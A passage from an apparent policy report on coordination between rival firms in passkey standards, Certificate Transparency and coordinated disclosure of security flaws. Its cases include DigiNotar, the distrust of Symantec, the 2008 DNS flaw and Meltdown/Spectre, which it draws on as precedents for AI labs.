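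Figures for actual logins are much lower. The nine companies in the 2025 *Passkey Index*, which included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok, reported that 36% of their accounts had a passkey and that 26% of sign-ins used one. Dashlane (2026), which sells a password manager, found that passkeys accounted for 28% of logins at Google, the leader in its data, in the year to June 2026, compared with 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay (as reported in Muncaster, 2026). People who pay for a password manager probably care more about security than most, so the general public may use passkeys less.

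These numbers are compatible because someone with one passkey and fifty passwords counts as an adopter in the Sapio survey but still types a password most of the time. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that even among security professionals, 43% still used passwords to log in at work, according to a survey by the security firms Yubico and Okta.

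Passkeys seem to work well for the people who use them. In the *Passkey Index*, 93% of passkey logins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. Passkey logins took 8.5 seconds on average, while traditional multi-factor logins, such as a password plus a texted code, took 31.2 seconds.

The comparison is imperfect. The companies supplied their own data to a body that exists to promote passkeys. The "other methods" include both texted codes and buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and people who set up a passkey may already be better with technology. But these factors are unlikely to fully explain a gap of 30 percentage points.

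Passkey use has risen most when a large company changed its own default. Google made passkeys the default for personal accounts in late 2023, and passkey logins to Google then rose by 352%, according to Help Net Security's *Passwordless adoption moves from hype to habit*. Microsoft did the same for new accounts in May 2025, and its passwordless sign-ins rose by 120%. SC Media's *Passkey use doubles year over year; Google, Amazon lead in authentications* reports Dashlane's conclusion that defaults like these increase adoption more than any amount of education.

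Google and Microsoft controlled access to their own accounts, so they needed nobody's agreement. (Browser makers have used the same kind of power to enforce rules on other companies' websites.) Very few companies have gone further and required passkeys. Muncaster mentions one, the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, which has set a spring 2027 deadline for Yahoo Japan users.

### Passkeys that could not leave

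The Alliance's members agreed early on how a login should work but took longer to agree on how people could move their passkeys between companies. Apple's and Google's built-in password managers each keep passkeys in the user's account with that company. Someone with 60 passkeys at Apple who switched to an Android phone might have had to create 60 new ones. Critics complained that this locked people in to one company.

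They had a point. Apple introduced passkeys in 2022 but did not let users export them to other companies' password managers until iOS 26, in September 2025. The companies had a strong reason to share the login protocol, because each needed the others' devices and websites to support it, but much less reason to make it easy for customers to leave.

Users can keep passkeys in more than one place. Many websites let a user register several passkeys for one account, so an iPhone owner can add another in an independent password manager. The owner can also use the phone to log in on a nearby computer from a different maker. These options help, but without an export function, someone with accounts at 60 websites has to register a second passkey at each one.

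The Alliance's main reply is a pair of draft specifications for moving passkeys, published in October 2024. The Credential Exchange Format defines a common way to record passkeys, passwords and other credentials, and the Credential Exchange Protocol is meant to let one company's password manager send them securely to another's. Until then there was no standard method, and people often moved their passwords in unencrypted files, the Alliance noted at the time. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung all contributed, SecurityWeek reported, as did independent password managers such as 1Password, Bitwarden and Dashlane, which had the most to gain.

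Speakers at a FIDO Alliance conference panel went too far when they cited the two specifications and called lock-in a misconception. The Alliance approved the format in August 2025, and Apple and Google have both given app developers a way to use it. But 1Password explained after the approval that the protocol was still unfinished, so passkeys could move only between apps on the same device.

On iOS 26, users can move passkeys between Apple's password manager and Bitwarden, according to Biometric Update's *Bitwarden among first to implement FIDO Credential Exchange standards on iOS 26*. Someone switching from an iPhone to an Android phone could therefore move their passkeys into Bitwarden on the old phone and then open Bitwarden on the new one. Moving passkeys into or out of Google's own password manager is harder. Dashlane supports the exchange standard on Android, but as of April 2026 an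 item on the FIDO Alliance's website described the feature as of limited use because Google and other major providers had not yet fully adopted the standard.

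## Certificate Transparency, public logs of website certificates

Unlike the FIDO Alliance, which cannot make any website accept passkeys, browser makers can enforce rules for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Since 2018 they have used this power to push nearly all new website certificates into public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. Google engineers designed it after a 2011 break-in at the Dutch company DigiNotar.

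### The DigiNotar break-in

When someone opens bank.example, the browser has to verify that the public key it receives belongs to the bank and not to a criminal intercepting the connection. So the website sends a certificate, a document that ties its domain name to its public key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Every browser relies on a list of trusted authorities and accepts a certificate if one of them has signed it.

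The weakness is that any authority can vouch for any domain, and there were several hundred of them, according to *Certificate Transparency* (2014), an article by Laurie, one of the Google engineers. Google's security therefore depended on the worst-run authority on the list, even if Google had never bought anything from it.

In June 2011 an intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers, and on 10 July issued the first forged certificate. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, identified 531 forgeries. That count may be incomplete, because the intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's records and had tampered with those records.

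One forged certificate covered every address ending in google.com. Anyone who held it and could redirect internet traffic could pose as Gmail and capture passwords, and most browsers would show no warning. Somebody did this to users in Iran for weeks. Browsers often check with an authority that a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's servers received such queries about the forged Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to how many people were affected, since several people can share an address and some browsers never check.

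DigiNotar had noticed the break-in on 19 July. It revoked the forged certificates it could find, but missed the one for Google and did not tell the public. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum about a warning from Chrome. The warning appeared because Google had built an extra check for its own certificates into the browser. Even Chrome would not have warned users about forged certificates for most other websites.

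The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, as did most browser makers that still trusted it, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The government had used DigiNotar's certificates for its own services. Laurie recounts that when the certificates stopped working, people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars, clear customs electronically or buy electricity on the international market.

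### How the logs work

Less than three months after the forgery became public, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed a remedy meant to make it at least very difficult for an authority to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) turned the idea into a full specification, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published as RFC 6962.

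Laurie considered several alternatives. Websites could announce in advance which keys were genuine (pinning), but a site that lost its key would be unreachable until the announcement expired. Independent "notaries" could scan the web and tell browsers whether they had seen a certificate before, but a new certificate usually means the site has renewed its old one, and the extra query would slow every page down. Building on the domain name system would have shifted trust to domain registries, whose security record Laurie thought was worse than the certificate authorities'.

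With public logs, authorities carry on issuing certificates, but they have to do it in the open:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several logs. An improper preliminary version counts as an improper certificate, so the authority cannot excuse it as a draft.
2. Each log checks that the submission leads back to a known authority, which keeps out spam. It immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is "a promise that the certificate will be published soon", as Langley put it on his blog, ImperialViolet (2012).
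3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the website.
4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the timestamps and refuses to connect if they are missing.
5. Within a fixed period, each log adds the certificate to its public record and signs a new summary of the whole record.
6. Monitors, which anyone can run, read every new entry and look for certificates that the domain's owner did not request.

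The logs would be little use if their operators could secretly delete an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into a single 32-byte hash.

A log with eight certificates, for example, hashes each one, which gives eight hashes. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root, which it signs. Changing a single letter in any certificate would change its hash, the hash of its pair, the hash covering its half of the log, and the root.

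Suppose someone wants proof that certificate 4 is in the log. The log supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes totalling 96 bytes: that of certificate 3, that of the pair 1–2, and that of the half containing 5–8. The person then hashes certificate 4 and combines the result with each of the three in turn, which should produce the signed root. Nobody knows a practical way to invent hashes that would produce the right root for a certificate that is not in the log.

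Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log with *n* certificates needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so a log with a billion certificates needs a proof of about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, and nobody has to download the other certificates.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. If the log held certificates 1–4 yesterday and holds 1–8 today, yesterday's root is the hash of the left half of today's tree. The log supplies the hash of the right half, and anyone who kept yesterday's root can combine the two and compare the result with today's root. If the operator had removed certificate 2 overnight, the result would not match today's root. The proof needs more hashes when yesterday's certificates do not exactly fill the left half of today's tree, but for a billion certificates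 it never needs more than 31.

The engineers had first wanted every certificate to carry a full inclusion proof. But a log runs on computers in several places, which have to agree on the order of entries before the log can produce a proof. A network failure could delay this agreement for hours or days. The certificate authorities would not delay sales that long, so the engineers settled for the timestamp.

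With this concession, the browser accepts a log operator's promise to publish a certificate before it is published, so a dishonest operator could issue a timestamp and never publish the certificate. But the timestamp is signed, so anyone who has it can later request an inclusion proof and, if none is provided, show publicly that the operator broke its promise. Requiring timestamps from more than one log also helps, since an attacker would then have to control a certificate authority and several logs at once.

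### How logging became compulsory

A certificate authority gains little by voluntarily publishing its mistakes, and a dishonest one has a strong reason not to. The plan in the 2013 specification was for browsers to eventually reject unlogged certificates, so that authorities would have to log them.

Chrome first required log timestamps on 1 January 2015, for extended-validation certificates, an expensive kind for which the authority also checks the identity of the organisation behind the website. Laurie reported in 2014, a few months before the deadline, that authorities responsible for more than 94% of certificates had agreed to include timestamps in these. Chrome extended the requirement to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple introduced its own requirement for certificates issued after 15 October 2018, and Firefox followed on desktop computers with version 135 in February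 2025.

Firefox users were partly protected during the seven-year gap. Websites want to work in every browser, so once Chrome and Safari required logging, honest authorities logged all their certificates. An attacker could still have used an unlogged forged certificate against Firefox users, but in a mass attack like the one in Iran, Chrome users would have seen warnings. Laurie had compared this effect to herd immunity. Because of it, logging could start with one large browser, without an agreement among all of them.

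### Symantec, the first large authority to fall

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google had found it in the public logs and that one copy was in a log run by DigiCert, a competitor of Symantec. The certificate came from an internal test, was valid for one day and probably harmed nobody.

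Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says that Google's engineers then found several more using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec reported 164 more certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. Google required Symantec to undergo an outside security audit and to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, two years before it required the same of everyone else.

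In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found another 108 improper Symantec certificates, according to *The start of the end for Symantec cert trust on Google's Chrome* (2017). Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without supervising them properly. In March, Google put the number of affected certificates at 30,000 or more. TechTarget reported that Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading, said the number was 127, and accused Google of singling it out. The figures seem to differ because Symantec counted certificates with an identified fault, while Google counted those that nobody could vouch for because the supervision had failed. Google's count was more relevant because Symantec's business depended on its certificates being trustworthy.

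Google could not drop Symantec overnight, as browser makers had done with DigiNotar, because Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates as of January 2015. Firefox's data suggested that Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the checks browsers made, though popular sites inflated that figure. Google also worried about acting alone, noting in its proposal that users often blame the browser if only one rejects a website.

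Google first proposed gradually shortening the accepted lifetime of Symantec's certificates to nine months. After four months of public argument, it chose a harsher plan with a longer timetable, which it set out for website owners in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). In April 2018, Chrome 66 would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when compulsory logging began. In October 2018, Chrome 70 would reject all certificates from Symantec's old systems.

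Symantec gave up the business before either date. It announced the sale to DigiCert in August 2017. Fortune's *Symantec Plans to Sell This Business for Nearly $1 Billion* (2017) described the sale as getting the company out of a feud with Google. Symantec, now called Gen Digital, says it received $950 million in cash and about 30% of DigiCert's shares.

The logs gave outsiders the evidence, and Chrome's market share gave Google the means to act on it. AI labs that agreed on a safety rule would also need a way to detect breaches and someone able to punish them. Even with unusually good evidence and a powerful enforcer, 37 months passed between the first bad certificate and the final removal, mainly because so many websites depended on the offender. DigiNotar, which mattered much less to the web, lasted 23 days after the Iranian user's post.

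### Voting on certificate lifetimes

Authorities and browser makers also write common rules through a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum. A proposal passes if it wins at least two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers and other software suppliers, not counting abstentions. Each side can therefore block the other, at least on paper.

Browser makers and certificate authorities argued for years over how long a certificate should last. The case for shorter lifetimes is that a domain may change hands while the old owner still holds a valid certificate for it. An authority can revoke a certificate early, but browsers do not reliably detect the revocation, whereas every browser checks the expiry date. The main objection to shorter lifetimes is that someone has to install each new certificate, and the website stops working if they forget.

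In February 2017 the certificate authorities voted down a proposal by Google to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 39 months to 398 days, and the following month the Forum settled on 825 days. During the debate Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that cutting lifetimes from two years to one, or even to 90 days, would make no significant difference to security, because a thief with a stolen key needs only a few days. Markham replied for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in *Certificate lifetimes* (2017) that this argument missed the reason for the change.

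Google tried again in 2019 with a better argument, about how quickly new rules take effect. Under the 825-day limit, an authority could check who controlled a domain and use that check 825 days later to issue a certificate valid for another 825 days. If the Forum banned a method of checking because it was unsafe, certificates based on that method could therefore remain valid for four and a half years. Limiting both periods to 398 days would cut that to a little over two years.

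CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven software suppliers voted yes, but the authorities voted 20 to 11 against, with two abstentions. The 35% in favour fell far short of two-thirds. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained why his company, Entrust, had voted no. Three authorities had surveyed their customers, and 82% of the 3,850 respondents were opposed. Three-quarters of Entrust's respondents replaced their certificates entirely by hand. He also complained that the browser makers had addressed "hypothetical security issues" without a comprehensive analysis of the benefits.

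The survey was good evidence that the change would be a nuisance, but much weaker evidence against making it, because the authorities had asked the people who would do the extra work and not the users whom a bad certificate might harm. DigiCert, one of the three that ran a survey, favoured the proposal even though 81% of its respondents opposed it. It missed the vote and apologised afterwards in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC22*. Its vote would have raised the share in favour only to 37.5%.

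In February 2020, five months after the vote, Apple announced that its devices would reject certificates valid for more than 398 days if they were issued on or after 1 September. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. Authorities could still have sold two-year certificates, but few customers would have bought ones that did not work on iPhones. The Forum then wrote the limit into its rules.

At the next vote, in April 2025, the Forum adopted Apple's proposal to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime in stages, to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. By then, authorities will also have to repeat their check of who controls a domain every ten days, so a certificate based on a faulty check will expire within 57 days of that check. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists 25 authorities in favour, none against and five abstaining. GoDaddy, GlobalSign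 and D-TRUST, which had voted no in 2019, voted yes this time, while Entrust abstained. All four browser makers that voted supported it.

Some of this was a real change of mind. Many more websites now renew their certificates automatically, which removes most of the nuisance of frequent renewal, and some authorities have found that they can sell the software for it. Sectigo endorsed the proposal, and its *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* (2025) describes the company as a leader in that software. But the authorities also knew from 2020 that Apple could impose a limit without them. If they had voted no, they might have lost their say over the timetable, and the one they voted for gave their customers almost four years to prepare for 47-day certificates.

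The Forum's vote was still useful to the browser makers because it gave all certificate authorities and their auditors the same set of rules. The authorities also know things about their customers that Apple does not.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply when a browser maker decides on its own to distrust a certificate authority. Browser makers that agree to do so together face more legal risk, because American courts have treated some joint refusals to deal with a company as illegal per se.

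The Symantec case fell in between. In May 2017 Gerv Markham of Mozilla expected a "3-way conversation between Symantec, Google and Mozilla" about the details, and he held it on a public mailing list. Markham's *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (2017) says he had suggested 1 November 2018 for the final removal, Google chose 23 October, and he planned to fit Firefox's releases around that date. Their proposed dates for rejecting the older certificates were more than four months apart, and Markham asked Mozilla's community whether to accept Google's date or act sooner. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* later attributed the outcome to "a consensus of cross-browser efforts".

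A plaintiff could have quoted that line in court. Google had also announced in January 2017 that it was setting up its own certificate authority, so it would soon compete with the company it was punishing. On the other hand, the browser makers had documented security reasons, argued in public with Symantec taking part, and let each company decide for itself. Google's final message described the matter "more as a product-level decision", wording that a lawyer would also have preferred.

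Symantec protested loudly but does not appear to have sued any browser maker, and no other distrusted certificate authority has brought a well-known antitrust case. A lawsuit would probably have come too late to help, because customers leave as soon as they hear that their certificates will stop working. A trial would also have drawn more attention to the authority's mistakes.

The CA/Browser Forum needs more care, because its members are direct competitors who vote on what all of them may sell. It publishes its proposals, votes and minutes. Its antitrust statement bars discussion of much the same topics as the FIDO Alliance's agreement, plus costs and unannounced services. Meetings open with a reminder of the Forum's rules, called the "note-well", and CA/Browser Forum's *Posts by tag Server Certificates* shows that the chair was still reading it out in April 2026. As in the FIDO Alliance,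 members can exclude patents from the royalty-free terms, but they have a shorter period to declare them, 30 days after a vote.

A limit on certificate lifetimes makes customers renew more often, but it would be hard to prove that sellers used the 398-day limit to increase sales, because most of them voted against it and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, gives certificates away. The browser makers face more legal risk under section 2, on monopolisation, because they set terms for an industry in which some of them now compete.

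### What the logs miss

Laurie and colleagues stated that the logs do not prevent anyone from issuing a bad certificate. Someone also has to check the logs for bad certificates, because a log does not show whether a domain's owner requested a certificate. A forgery can do damage before anyone notices it, and an authority or browser maker then has to block it.

Large companies can watch the logs themselves, and several services do it for smaller ones, but monitoring is easy to get wrong. In September 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that itself runs logs, learned that a Croatian certificate authority had issued certificates for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service without permission. The first was issued in February 2024 and had been in the public logs for well over a year. Only Microsoft's software trusted that authority, which limited the damage.

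A dishonest log could also show one version of its record to a victim's browser and another to monitors, and each version would pass every check on its own. In the original design, browsers, websites and monitors would detect this by comparing the roots they had seen, which the engineers called gossip. Laurie wrote in 2014 that gossip was the only part of the system that was not straightforward, and browsers never adopted it on a large scale. In practice, the main protection is still the requirement for timestamps from several logs.

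That protection depends on the logs being independent, and few organisations run one. Those that do include Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt, most of which also issue certificates. Until 2022 Chrome required one of the timestamps to come from a log run by Google, so for several years certificate authorities depended on Google both to trust their certificates and to log them. Running a log is expensive and earns nothing directly. The work will also grow, because a website that now renews its certificate once a year will add about eight a year to the logs when the 47-day limit takes effect.

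In 2024 Let's Encrypt introduced Sunlight, a log design by the engineer Filippo Valsorda that is cheaper to run. A log of the 2013 type must compute an answer to each query, usually from a large database. Sunlight publishes the Merkle tree as ordinary files that never change once they are full, so any web host can store and deliver them cheaply, and monitors compute the proofs themselves. It also adds each certificate to the tree before returning a timestamp, which takes about a second and largely removes the old delay between promising to publish a certificate and publishing it. Chrome began accepting logs of this kind in 2025, and Let's Encrypt announced that year that it would retire its older ones.

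Google and Cloudflare announced a more radical experiment in October 2025, prompted by the large signatures needed to resist quantum computers. In their Merkle tree certificates, an authority signs the root of a tree containing a batch of certificates, and each website sends its visitors a short proof that its certificate is in the tree, instead of several signatures. A certificate therefore works only if it is in the log. Laurie and his colleagues had wanted something close to this before the authorities objected to the delay.

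## Coordinated disclosure of security flaws

DigiNotar kept quiet about its break-in for weeks, which let the attack on Gmail users continue. But a software company that learns of a flaw in its own product has a good reason to keep quiet until a fix is ready, because an earlier announcement would also inform attackers. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds the flaw reports it privately, the companies concerned prepare a fix in secret, and then they publish the flaw and the fix.

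Coordinated disclosure involves rival companies because one flaw may affect dozens of them. Their products use the same free software libraries, protocols and chips. If one company releases its fix first, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack the customers of companies that have not finished theirs. Each company therefore needs its competitors to keep the flaw secret until its own fix is ready.

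### From report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*. Two international standards, ISO/IEC 29147 and ISO/IEC 30111, cover how a company should receive reports and handle them, but they mostly assume one finder and one company. FIRST, an association of security response teams, wrote guidance for harder cases in FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). In outline, the procedure is:

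1. **Report.** The finder sends a technical description to the company responsible. If the company doesn't answer, or too many companies are affected, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. **Validation.** The company checks that the flaw is real, judges how urgent it is and works out who else might have it.
3. **Embargo.** Everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret until a set date, while they prepare fixes. A coordinator can bring in other affected companies.
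4. **Joint fix.** The companies write and test their fixes, sharing technical details where they need to.
5. **Publication.** They release the fixes and warnings together, normally with a common reference number so that customers can tell that the warnings concern the same flaw.
6. **Installation.** Users install the fix. Until they do, attackers can still use the flaw against them.

Nobody can force a company to respect an embargo. FIRST suggests that groups sharing such secrets expel members who leak them, and exclusion does happen. In 2017 the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, fixed a Wi-Fi flaw weeks before the agreed date. Mathy Vanhoef, who had found the flaw, had given them permission but regretted it, and announced that he would notify them later about future flaws.

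Companies have a fairly strong incentive to cooperate, because one that leaks a flaw also exposes its own customers. But FIRST lists "perceived competitive advantage" among the reasons a company may withhold information from its peers.

### Google's deadline

For over a decade, Google's security researchers let companies set their own timetables for fixing reported flaws, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of Google's competitors. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Attackers sometimes found the same flaws in the meantime.

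Google's Project Zero began publishing each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix existed. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft complained that its customers would suffer. The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for fixes that were nearly ready.

From then until July 2025, companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day grace period. The remaining 60, or 3%, became public without a fix. The fixes made during the grace period suggest that companies were working to the deadline, though it is hard to know how fast they would have been without one. Project Zero also reports that one company responded 40% faster than before, based on a comparison of flaws in the same product over seven years.

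One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps criminals. Project Zero answered that a typical report describes only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw anyway. This argument was reasonable when building the rest took weeks of expert work.

As with Chrome's certificate rules, Google can set the disclosure deadline without agreement from Microsoft or Apple, and it enforces the deadline by threatening to publish the flaw.

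### The DNS flaw of 2008

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as bank.example into the numerical addresses that computers use. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to make DNS servers accept false addresses. A criminal could have used it to send a bank's customers to a fake site even if they typed the bank's name correctly. The weakness was in the protocol, so it affected products from Microsoft, Cisco, the makers of the most popular free DNS software and many others.

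Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, one of the engineers who had worked on that free software, about the flaw, and on 31 March sixteen people met in secret at Microsoft's headquarters. They agreed on a fix and a common release date. On 8 July, 99 days after the meeting, the companies released their updates together, and CERT/CC coordinated the announcement.

The fix added randomness to each DNS query, which made false replies much harder to pass off as real. It revealed little about Kaminsky's discovery because it protected against a range of attacks. One DNS program had included it since 1999. FIRST uses the case as an example of poor communication between companies with similar products, because people had recommended the measure on public mailing lists for years, but many products still lacked it until a working attack existed.

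Kaminsky planned to give the details at a conference on 6 August, and asked other researchers not to speculate before then. Some doubted that he had found anything new, so he explained the flaw privately to a few sceptics, including one at the security firm Matasano. On 21 July another researcher publicly guessed most of the details, and Matasano accidentally published a post that confirmed them. The company quickly removed the post, but copies had already spread, and attack software was available within two days.

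Most importantly, the flaw stayed secret until the fix was released, but it became public 16 days before the conference. Kaminsky found that among DNS servers that people tested on a website, the share still vulnerable fell from 86% just after the release to 52% by 24 July. The site's users were not a random sample, but millions of people were clearly still exposed.

Under the embargo, a company whose update was ready in May had to wait until July for its competitors. This is the closest precedent so far for a coordinated delay among AI labs, because rivals agreed to hold back something that would have helped their customers. But they held back a fix while they kept selling the products, so none of them lost sales by waiting.

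### Meltdown and Spectre

The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws in computer processors, lasted more than twice as long and worked less well. The flaws let one program read another's data, such as passwords. This was especially dangerous in cloud data centres, where unrelated customers share the same machines.

Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other researchers in Austria, Germany and the United States independently found some or all of them within months. Under Google's usual rule, Horn would have published at the end of August. But a fix required changes to chips' internal software, operating systems and cloud services, so Google agreed to wait, and the companies chose 9 January 2018 as the disclosure date.

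By then Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some of the companies that distribute the free operating system Linux also knew about the flaws, which were still secret. According to the Wall Street Journal, Intel had also told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told the US government. American officials worried that the Chinese government might have learned of the flaws from these two companies, although nobody showed that it had.

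The groups left out included most small cloud companies, the developers of OpenBSD, CERT/CC and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber response team. CERT/CC learned of the flaws along with the public, and its first notice advised people to replace their processors, but it soon withdrew this advice. Some smaller cloud companies, including Scaleway and Packet, set up a shared chat channel to work out what to do.

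Even the companies told about the flaws in advance could not always work together. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, later complained that Intel had kept the Linux companies apart, so each had to prepare its own fix, and that the wider group of developers could not start cooperating until late December.

The embargo broke because Linux developers write their code in public. Outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how the system protects memory, with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that his company's chips did not need the change, and gave the reason. The Register reported on 2 January that Intel chips had a serious flaw. Google and the other researchers published the next day, 216 days after Horn's report and six days before the planned date. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing its first updates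 because they caused some computers to restart unexpectedly.

Two days later, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They asked who had proposed the embargo and why, when the companies had informed the government and CERT/CC, and whether anyone had considered the effect on companies outside the group. Google replied that it had let the chipmakers decide whether to tell the government. Intel replied that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Intel declined to attend a Senate committee hearing in July 2018.

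Intel's reason for not telling the government was weak. The embargo existed because attackers might exploit the flaws, and the government ran many of the vulnerable computers.

### Who gets to know

Telling more organisations about a flaw before it is made public makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, a flaw shared with 16 would have an 85% chance of staying secret, and one shared with 100 only 37%. But organisations that aren't told can start work on a fix only when the flaw becomes public, which is also when attackers start work on exploiting it.

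It is natural to give early notice of a flaw to the companies that protect the most users, but this favours large companies over their smaller competitors. When the Meltdown and Spectre flaws became public on 3 January 2018, Google, Microsoft and Amazon could all assure cloud customers that they had already protected most of their systems, while smaller cloud companies could not. None of the smaller companies appears to have brought an antitrust case, but a group of leading firms that shares valuable information and excludes the rest raises concerns under competition law.

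By default, Project Zero refuses to share its reports with third parties, even those affected by the flaw. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. It has granted exceptions to its deadlines only five times in 12 years, covering ten reports. The exception for Meltdown and Spectre was by far the longest.

Another approach is to give everyone limited information. In 2016 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, gave five days' notice that they would release fixes for serious flaws. Since July 2025 Project Zero has named the company and product within about a week of reporting each flaw, without giving technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the aim was to alert firms that build on someone else's component and often receive its fixes late. The notice doesn't help these firms write a fix, but they learn which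 company to ask.

### How American law made room for sharing

The DNS vendors of 2008 did not ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. By 2014 the department had reviewed only one arrangement for sharing cybersecurity information, a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the energy industry. In October 2000 the department told EPRI that it did not intend to challenge exchanges of information on vulnerabilities and attacks, as long as participants did not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

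Many companies were more cautious than the DNS vendors because their lawyers had warned that sharing any information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. On 10 April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure them with the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. The agencies would apply the rule of reason and look at the purpose of the exchange, the kind of information and the likely effect on competition. They considered antitrust problems highly unlikely when companies shared details of malicious software, because such details are technical and do little to help companies raise prices. Bill Baer, the head of the department's Antitrust Division, called the policy an "antitrust no-brainer", according to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Release Policy Statement on Antitrust Implications of Information Sharing*.

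Companies also wanted a law because the agencies' policy statement left them open to lawsuits from private plaintiffs and state attorneys general. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that the statement provided no safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for companies that meet stated conditions.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, 20 months after the statement. The Act exempts private companies from antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures with one another, or help one another to prevent, investigate or limit a threat. The Act's definition of an indicator includes security vulnerabilities. Sharing is voluntary and companies do not need prior permission, but they must remove personal information unrelated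 to the threat.

The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of information about future competitive planning. Two AI labs could probably rely on its protection to warn each other about a break-in, but not to compare release dates.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the Act may have changed little about what was legal but made the law far clearer. Its authors contributed to a 2026 bill that would give AI companies similar protection, so they have an interest in the older law looking successful. Still, a company lawyer can approve a phone call much faster by pointing to a statute than by analysing the likely effect on competition.

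Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has since had trouble keeping it in force. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, came back into force on 12 November, lapsed again at the end of January 2026 and was restored a few days later. A stopgap funding bill in September moved the next expiry to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

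Almost nobody in Congress objects to information sharing itself. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, has blocked a long extension of the Act because he wants to attach limits on the government's contacts with social media companies. In November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. The House version includes it and the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). A change in the committee's leadership could break the deadlock in 2027, but the Act is due to expire before then.

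The lapses give some evidence of how much the Act matters. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) reports that sharing slowed but did not collapse in autumn 2025. The security chief of a health-industry group saw less willingness to share with the government, and companies involved lawyers more often. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of firms that share threat information, saw little change among existing participants but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new ones (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)).

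The gap in legal protection lasted only six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to close it, so permanent repeal might do more harm. But the evidence suggests that companies depend less on the protection once they know and trust one another, and AI labs are mostly still starting to build that trust.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

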